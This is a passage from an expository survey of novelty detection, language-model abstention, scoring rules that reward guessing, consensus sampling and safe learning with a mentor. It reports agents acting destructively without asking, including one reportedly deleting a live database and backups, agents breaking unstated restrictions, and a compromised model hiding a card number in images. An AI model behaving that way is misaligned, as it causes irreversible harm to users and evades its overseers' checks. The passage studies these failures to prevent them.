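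The theorem requires only that no region give two classes identical weights, and normal training is very unlikely to produce such a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't help, because the classifier then reaches the same confidence a little further from the data. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. It also doesn't apply to every classifier. Hein and colleagues proved that if the scores fall to zero with distance from the training examples, as in a radial basis function network, the classifier gives all classes about equal probability far from the data.

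A classifier can fail to recognise that an input is unfamiliar when it closely resembles something the classifier knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance between features had an AUC of 0.537 for distinguishing dogs from the known classes, barely better than guessing.

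### Asking how likely the input is

An alternative is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model learns a probability density over images, and the system rejects any image to which the model assigns a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then giving it photographs of house numbers.

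The model assigned *higher* likelihood to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. It needed 2.389 bits per dimension to encode the house numbers and 3.464 for the photographs, and fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

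In many dimensions, a point can have high density without being typical. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, is densest at its centre, yet nearly every sample lies about 55 units from there because small deviations in thousands of directions add up. A point at the centre would pass any density test although it resembles no sample. For one restricted type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain their result by the averages and variances of the two image collections and the curvature of the model.

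Li, Lu and colleagues think the method uses the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is new depend on the ratio p(x | new)/p(x | known), and a generative model estimates only the denominator. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones a bell curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, so the method rates them equally likely to be new, although −2 is almost certainly known. A wrong model centred far to the left would detect new inputs better, because its density falls steadily as x increases, but choosing that model would require knowing where the new inputs would be.

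### Do better classifiers detect novelty better?

Despite these problems, ordinary progress in classification has helped a lot. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers' accuracy on known classes with their AUC at detecting new ones. The correlation was 0.95 on the standard small benchmarks. Across different network designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

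Experiments that changed the training provide better evidence than a correlation. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, a plain softmax classifier had a reported AUC of 0.577, and specialized methods reached 0.793. Longer training, more varied images and softened labels raised the plain classifier to 0.827. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability gave 0.830, because softmax discards the overall size of the scores, and new classes tend to produce smaller scores. Much of the apparent progress in specialized methods could therefore have come from better ordinary training.

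Vaze and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers are better calibrated, and so have low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. But calibration describes only cases from the known classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99% confident when it labels a tractor.

Their detector also did worse when the new categories were similar to the known ones. They sorted new ImageNet categories by distance from the known ones in the dataset's category tree, and the detector's AUC was 0.787 on the distant set and 0.728 on the close one. Increasing the number of randomly chosen new categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUC by only about 0.006, so similarity mattered far more than the number of categories.

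Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a better classifier can't remove this limit, because its training objective doesn't require it to learn what separates known classes from everything else. Confidence scores measure uncertainty about which known label applies, so they can be low for a familiar ImageNet photograph that contains several objects. These scores separated such photographs from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. With thresholds that accepted 95% of known images, confidence methods accepted over 60% of images of new classes on average across 14 networks. A language model that classified pairs of sentences with 96.3% accuracy accepted more than 92% of pairs from a different task.

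Li, Lu and colleagues also tested how well the networks' features separate known images from new ones. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on features from both, although a real detector would have no new images to train on. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUC fell more than 0.05 short of perfect on new classes close to ImageNet's. They call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. But real detectors did worse, and choosing the features that best distinguished one set of new images from known ones made detection worse on other sets.

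The obvious fixes have similar problems. One fix is to add an "anything else" class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters. Another fix, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy on altered versions of the known classes by over 10%.

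A third repair measures disagreement among many models that fit the data, which is close to what a version-space learner does. Li, Lu and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew, because the models came to agree everywhere, including on things they had never seen. The papaya learner has the same flaw, since it would accept an orange traffic cone as a tasty papaya if "orange" were the only rule left.

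### What can be proved

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm trained only on known classes can be guaranteed to approach the best available detector as its data grow. The guarantee must hold in every situation within a specified range.

No algorithm can do this in all situations. Suppose an unfamiliar fruit sometimes has the same colour and softness as a papaya. Whether to reject a fruit with that appearance depends on how common the unfamiliar kind is, and a learner can't find that out from papayas alone. Fang and colleagues then showed that even if known and new inputs never overlap, detection is impossible when three conditions all hold: the hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, it contains for each input some rule that rejects it, and there is no finite limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. Many ordinary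 classes of rules meet all three.

There are exceptions. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per colour, a number with about 7,400 digits, so a guarantee that holds only in the long run is not much use for them.

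*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a lack of overlap between known and new inputs does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn to tell them apart, even if it can use any rule and as many examples as the situation requires. New inputs can lie arbitrarily close to known ones, so a finite sample never settles where the known region ends. The problem becomes solvable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates the two. The algorithm accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the examples would make it new, which here means accepting everything within τ of a training example and rejecting the rest.

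Suppose known papayas have a softness between 0 and 10, and anything new differs from all of them by more than 0.5. The scale can be divided into 20 intervals of length 0.5, with the detector accepting everything in an interval that contains at least one example. It then never accepts anything new, and wrongly rejects only known papayas from intervals with no examples. With n examples, it rejects at most a fraction 20/(2.718n) of known papayas on average, which falls below 1% at 736 examples. With ten measurements instead of one, the same argument requires at least 20¹⁰ cells, about ten trillion, so the detector would need impractically many examples unless the data occupy only a small part of the space.

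These worst-case results don't contradict Vaze and colleagues' findings. A detector can work well on wolves and tractors and still fail on some other combination of known and new classes. But someone who deploys a detector usually can't know in advance which combination will come up. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Near and far novelty on current benchmarks

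The most widely used comparison is OpenOOD. It divides new datasets into near and far by their similarity to the known data (Genç and colleagues, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, 2026). *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a recent method built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images paired with text. CIFAR-100 is related to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and NINCO is a hand-picked set of difficult photographs.

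| Known classes | New images | Novelty | AUC | New images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.918 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.000 | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.842 | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.000 | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | Near | 0.842 | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 0.967 | 18.2% |

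A system with an AUC of 0.842 can still miss most new kinds of object. If 50 of 1,000 photographs showed new kinds as difficult as NINCO's, then at the threshold in the table the system would flag about 20 of them and miss the other 30. It would also flag about 48 familiar photographs. CLIP's pretraining probably included many of NINCO's "new" kinds, so the test is easier than one with truly unfamiliar objects.

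Older methods also do worse on near novelty than on far novelty. In a comparison in *RankOOD* (2025), OpenMax had an average error rate of 33.1% on far novelty, slightly better than plain softmax's 35.4%, but 63.5% on near novelty, worse than softmax's 54.8%. This fits Bendale and Boult's own warning about close variants of known classes. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that one method based on distances between features had an AUC of 0.467 on near novelty on CIFAR-100, which is worse than guessing, and 0.665 on far novelty.

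Part of the gap in detection performance between near and far datasets on the ImageNet test comes from how the datasets are sorted. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's categories are so varied that OpenOOD sorts new datasets by how hard they are to detect instead of by strict similarity in meaning. Detectors will therefore do worse on the "near" sets by construction. The CIFAR splits aren't sorted by difficulty, and the gap there is just as clear.

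An older ImageNet test has worse problems. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found the same photograph of an igloo in both the known and the supposedly far sets. It also measured how closely images from the four "far" collections resembled a sample of ImageNet photographs. A cut-off that kept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images also kept between 93.7% and 99.3% of the "far" images. Those images may still show new kinds of things, but they aren't far from ImageNet by that measure.

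Tuning is another reason for caution. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) points out that researchers developed most detectors on everyday photographs, and its own comparison required a search for new settings on each benchmark. OpenOOD supplies examples of novelty for tuning. For ImageNet, these are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection is part of the far test. A detector tuned on these images gets some help with the kind of novelty in the test, which a system in use would not get.

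## Do current language models know when to abstain?

A language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can write "I don't know" in reply to any question, so it doesn't need a separate "unknown" class like the one in OpenMax. The hard part is deciding when to write it. A question may rest on a false assumption, leave out a fact the answer depends on, or have no known answer.

### Signals of ignorance

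A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this can be a good guide to whether the answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, whose probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. In free text, the probability is harder to use because it measures how likely a particular wording is, and the probability of a single answer is split among wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

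Another signal is agreement among repeated samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Such disagreement is a good reason to abstain. But consistent answers can still be false, because a model that has learned a popular myth can repeat it every time.

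The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 70% sure". This is more generated text, so it means something only if training has tied it to accuracy. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe a method called RLCR that does so. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 and receives the reward

y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, it earns 0.49 on average by stating 70% and only 0.40 by stating 100%, so an honest number pays best.

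The last option is to train the model to abstain directly, without producing a number. Its abstentions then reflect the tradeoff between errors and refusals that the training rewarded, and nobody can adjust a threshold afterwards unless the training allowed for it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

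### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of abstention is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and ended up with 20, including three they made by altering standard tests. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions and covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
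- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information is incomplete
- the user's intention is unclear

In one example, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the model is asked how much to give but isn't told the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made similar cases from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question in each problem. They also kept the original versions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining.

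Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. For example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had about the same average recall as the version with 8 billion.

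Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects the training had targeted. When they raised the reasoning budget of one of the models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and fell on another. The models often invented the missing information, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer.

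The same judge scored both models in each pair, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the drop. But two pairs are a small sample, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The loss may also be avoidable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the claim in its title, and Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall with a system prompt (standing instructions) that described when to abstain.

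The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't describe the systems of late 2026. The 2026 results below come from small models trained to abstain and from larger ones working as agents.

### How grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain in two parts why models guess. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The chance of meeting something new is about equal to the share of observations that have appeared exactly once, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors.

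This doesn't make false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. That program is close to the memorization algorithm from knows-what-it-knows learning, and it generalizes about as badly.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but can't lose one. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit but might still have scored an abstention below a flawed answer.

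They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.75, this formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2. The table gives the expected score for answering the birthday question under both rules, each of which gives 0 for abstaining.

| Chance that the answer is right | Accuracy only | Wrong answers lose 3 points |
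|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under the first rule, the model should name a date even if it is picking one at random. Under the second, it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The second rule is Chow's rule with a confidence threshold t of 0.75 and an abstention penalty of 1 − t, or 0.25.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. The second model has the higher accuracy, 70% to 60%. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, however, it scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the first model scores 60.

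The arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under ordinary grading, but not how much of the problem grading causes. In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3 released after successive stages of its training. Recall fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, as expected if grading encourages guessing. But on questions with incomplete background information, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example replies. They suspect that those examples contained too few incomplete questions, which better grading alone wouldn't fix.

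Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A single penalty applies equally to a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose, and they consider it impractical to match each penalty to the real harm. A biography can contain nine true statements and one false one, so it can't be graded simply as "right", "wrong" or "I don't know". Some errors can't be detected from the question and answer alone, as when someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobiles. The proposal also leaves open whether a model can estimate its chances well enough to use the target. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time will follow the instructions and still lose an average of one point per answer.

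### Training a model to give up

One approach trains a model on its own judgements of what it can do. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model invent tasks that it classed as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight more times. The reward was the share of those judgements that matched the majority, so seven matches out of eight earned 0.875.

After 25 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of whether its judgements were consistent rose from 33.6% to 43.1%. On SelfAware, a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. F1 combines recall with precision, which here is the share of abstentions that were justified. These gains are modest, and the reward does not depend on whether a judgement is right, so a model that always claimed it could do everything would receive the maximum reward. During training, the models drifted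 towards tasks that were too easy or too complicated because these produced more agreement, and Kale and Dhami had to filter out such tasks.

Arora and colleagues instead reward a model for its actual results, giving 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention or other safe fallback, and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. To maximize its expected reward, the model should attempt a problem only when its chance of success is above c. In practice, standard reinforcement learning often taught the model to abstain every time. On a maze task with an easy safe exit, this happened at every tested value of c of 0.3 or more.

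This happens because a rare outcome has little influence on training. Suppose c = 0.4, and a model falls back 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time. In a simple version with one adjustable score per outcome, the expected reward changes by about 0.0006 per unit change in the success score. Training therefore barely pushes the model to try again, although success is worth more than twice as much as falling back.

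Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm gives a rare success much more weight. In the same example, the incentive is about 0.6, a thousand times larger. The drawback is that, under the new objective, the ideal policy never gives up with certainty on a problem the model can sometimes solve. With c = 0.8 and a 10% chance of success, it still attempts the problem about 22% of the time, whereas under the original reward it would never try.

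Arora and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with instructions that specified five levels of caution. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while the share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

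That is a large improvement, but such a model is still far from a knows-what-it-knows learner. It solved at most 20.9% of the problems at the boldest setting, so it solved at most 17.8% at the cautious setting. It therefore answered no more than about 27% of the problems at the cautious setting, and at least a third of those answers were wrong.

The training carried over to some other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine and morality, the model's F1 was 0.677 at the most cautious setting, against 0.590 for the standard instruction-trained version of the same size. In Minesweeper, where hitting a mine ends the game, an agent trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. An agent trained without a reward for playing safe won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues have not tested the method on coding agents or long tasks,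 where a safe fallback is harder to define than in Minesweeper.

### Consensus sampling

All these methods rely on a model's own signals, which are of little use if the model itself can't be trusted. A compromised model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, and some ways of doing this are provably undetectable from the picture alone. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose comparing several models and abstaining when they don't agree enough. The method assumes that at least s of the k models are safe, but it doesn't require knowing which ones.

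1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Release the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the output isn't released, try again. Abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1% to an output, the ratio is 1.5/2, so the method releases it 75% of the time. A picture with a hidden message might have a probability of 60% under the model that made it and 0.01% under each of the other two. The method would release it about 0.05% of the time.

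The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of producing and releasing a particular output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which can't be more than the average probability that the s safest models assign to it. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives the bound. The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

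How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. Overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they share no outputs. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 10% takes 22 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 22 times that of the safe models. If those models produce something unsafe once in a million outputs, the limit is 22 in a million.

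For long texts, though, even good models may have almost no overlap, because there are so many ways to write the same thing. The method would then nearly always abstain, so it is better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never released an altered picture, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true leak rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because both ordinary sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely.

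Like the scheme for a mixture of good and bad predictors, consensus sampling fails if the supposedly good models share a fault. For example, some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models, which would then agree on a harmful answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also argues that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes excluding models that look unsafe on a given task.

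### Do agents stop to ask?

An agent is a language model that can take actions such as running commands or editing files, so its wrong guesses can do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The instruction hadn't restricted the agent to the test environment.

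In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated this kind of situation with 69 routine tasks in running software services, such as deleting old branches of code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested three models in different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and turned off the usual requests for confirmation.

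| Harness and model | Runs where the agent asked the user | Runs with a wrong target or excessive action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 55.8–67.8% for these violations, but that is the share of runs in which the agent acted, not of all runs.)

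The agents often acted when they should have asked. A quarter of the instructions identified the target exactly, so a perfect agent would have acted on those without asking. But the agents still acted in about 60% of runs when the target was vaguest, and only 8.6% of those runs were safe and correct, compared with 67.9% of the runs in which they acted when the target was clearest.

The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, perhaps because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Higher stakes barely changed how often they acted (65.5% of low-impact runs and 64.0% of high-impact ones), although Chow's rule requires more confidence when a mistake does more harm. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking an explicit option.

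Newer models have similar trouble with unclear permissions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. It used 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were made ambiguous or left out. Unclear goals reduced the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the test gave no reply. Unclear restrictions reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but they reduced compliance with the restrictions by 73.0 points.

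That last number overstates the agents' carelessness, because the scoring included rules that some versions of the task never mentioned. The agents could still have asked what they were allowed to do, but they seldom did so where it mattered. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of the agents' questions by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result under full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the violations, so most violations must have come from runs in which the agent asked nothing.

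Training can make agents ask more questions. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of cases across both vague and clear instructions. But asking more doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask a simulated user about programming tasks before starting work. The model matched GPT-5's 36.8% success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, and performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. People also stop reading questions closely when there are too many. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic attributes partly to fatigue.

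## Can an agent avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help?

An agent that deletes a company's only backups can't make up for it by working well afterwards. Most learning theory, however, assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. A learner usually guarantees low regret by trying everything, since a recoverable mistake matters little over a long run.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

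In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong without that assumption. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which from anything it has seen.

Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the run lasts a million steps. Two possible worlds are identical except that left and right are swapped. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected loss is about (1 − p) million in the world where Heaven is on the left and p million in the other. The two losses add up to a million, so whatever algorithm the agent uses, its expected loss is at least half a million in at least one of the worlds. An optimistic explorer such as Rmax walks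 through one of the doors, and a pessimistic one can't avoid the unknown because both doors are unknown.

Theorists usually exclude irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can get back from any state, or by resetting it to the start periodically. Some compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell does perfectly by that measure, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that algorithms designed for such settings eventually enter every trap they encounter if they cover a wide enough range of environments. This is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery or on a spacecraft.

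An agent with a mentor can solve Heaven or Hell by asking one question. The problem is harder when the agent keeps facing choices like this, in situations that never repeat exactly, and can't ask every time. We want both its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks to approach zero.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Even small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% chance of disaster at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Any positive result therefore needs extra assumptions, and the proposals below differ mainly in which ones they make.

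### Making the mistakes beforehand

One option is to let the agent fail where failure does no harm. *Online Learning 2* describes one such idea from Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda. The learner must choose among several policies, called "arms." During an exploration phase, it may pick catastrophic policies, because the consequences are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate them. It must then commit to a policy that almost never causes a catastrophe.

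Catastrophes are hard to find by testing because they are rare. Suppose a policy fails on one ordinary input in a million. A tester who draws ordinary inputs needs about 4.6 million trials to be 99% sure of seeing a failure. Taylor's learner instead draws inputs from a guess about where each policy fails. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of that input's probability among real failures. If a = 100, each trial has at least a 1 in 100 chance of producing a failure, so about 460 trials are enough.

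The learner then corrects for having sampled dangerous cases more often than they occur. If the guess makes a failure 10,000 times as common in the trials as in ordinary use, each failure counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Ten failures in a thousand trials would then give an estimated risk of 10 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in a million. The number of trials required depends on a, not on how rare catastrophes are.

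*Online Learning 2* acknowledges that its assumptions are demanding. The guess has to contain a grain of truth for every policy, so it must allow even for types of failure that nobody has imagined. At least one policy must carry no risk, and the learner must know how often each input comes up in ordinary use. Testing must also stay separate from deployment, because failures in the simulation are harmless only if the system can't escape it.

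The simulation must also closely resemble the real world. Kosoy is concerned with tasks where it doesn't, so the agent has to learn while doing the task.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

In Kosoy's model, the agent can act itself or return ⊥ to have an advisor act while it watches. In every state, the advisor must avoid entering a trap and must have a probability above some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. That probability could be as low as 5%, so a safe advisor can choose worse actions most of the time.

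The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves.

1. Pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether every surviving hypothesis allows that the advisor might take it in this state.
3. If they all do, take the action. If any of them rules it out, delegate to the advisor.
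4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent considers two hypotheses. Either Heaven is on the left and the advisor goes left, or Heaven is on the right and the advisor goes right. Each hypothesis rules out an action that the other allows, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor goes left, which eliminates the hypothesis that Heaven is on the right.

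This is similar to the enumeration algorithm, except that the hypotheses have to agree only on whether an action is safe, not on whether it is best. As long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, the real advisor might take any action that all the remaining hypotheses allow, so such an action can't lead into a trap. Among the safe actions, the agent can look for better ones than the advisor usually picks.

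Kosoy's bounds depend on the agent's horizon, or how far ahead it looks, but much more on the number of hypotheses, N. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls by a factor of ten, and the number of delegations rises by only about a factor of ten. The worst-case bound contains N⁶, so doubling N requires a horizon more than 64 times as long for the same average regret. With 1,000 hypotheses, reducing average regret to 1% would take a horizon of about 10²⁶ steps, even ignoring the other factors.

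The proof also requires a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent can then eventually ask about every state, whereas in the real world it will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop both limits in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent can consider infinitely many models of the world, such as every model a computer program can describe, and a model can depend on the entire history so far. The agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

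Suppose there are three models and two plans.

| Model | Probability | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 17% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 3% | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the agent considers only A and B. The worst case is 0.5 for the familiar plan and 0.8 for the novel plan, so it picks the novel plan. With β = 0.98, it must also consider C, which lowers the novel plan's worst case to 0, so it picks the familiar plan.

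Pessimism alone would stop the agent from learning, so it can hand control to a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It hands over control if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

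Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody thought to describe the event or would recognise it.

The proof uses an imaginary "doom model", which can be built for any event E, such as the release of a toxic gas. The model matches the real world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before E can therefore count against it, and if β is high enough, the agent always includes it among the models it considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or asks the mentor.

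The β required depends on the doom model's initial probability w. The chance that the agent causes E is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million and we want to be 99% sure that the agent won't cause E, β has to be at least 0.99999999. More experience can make the true model more probable, but it can't improve the doom model's odds relative to the true model, because the two make the same predictions. If the agent starts out favouring simple models, β may therefore have to be extremely close to 1 to prevent a complicated catastrophe.

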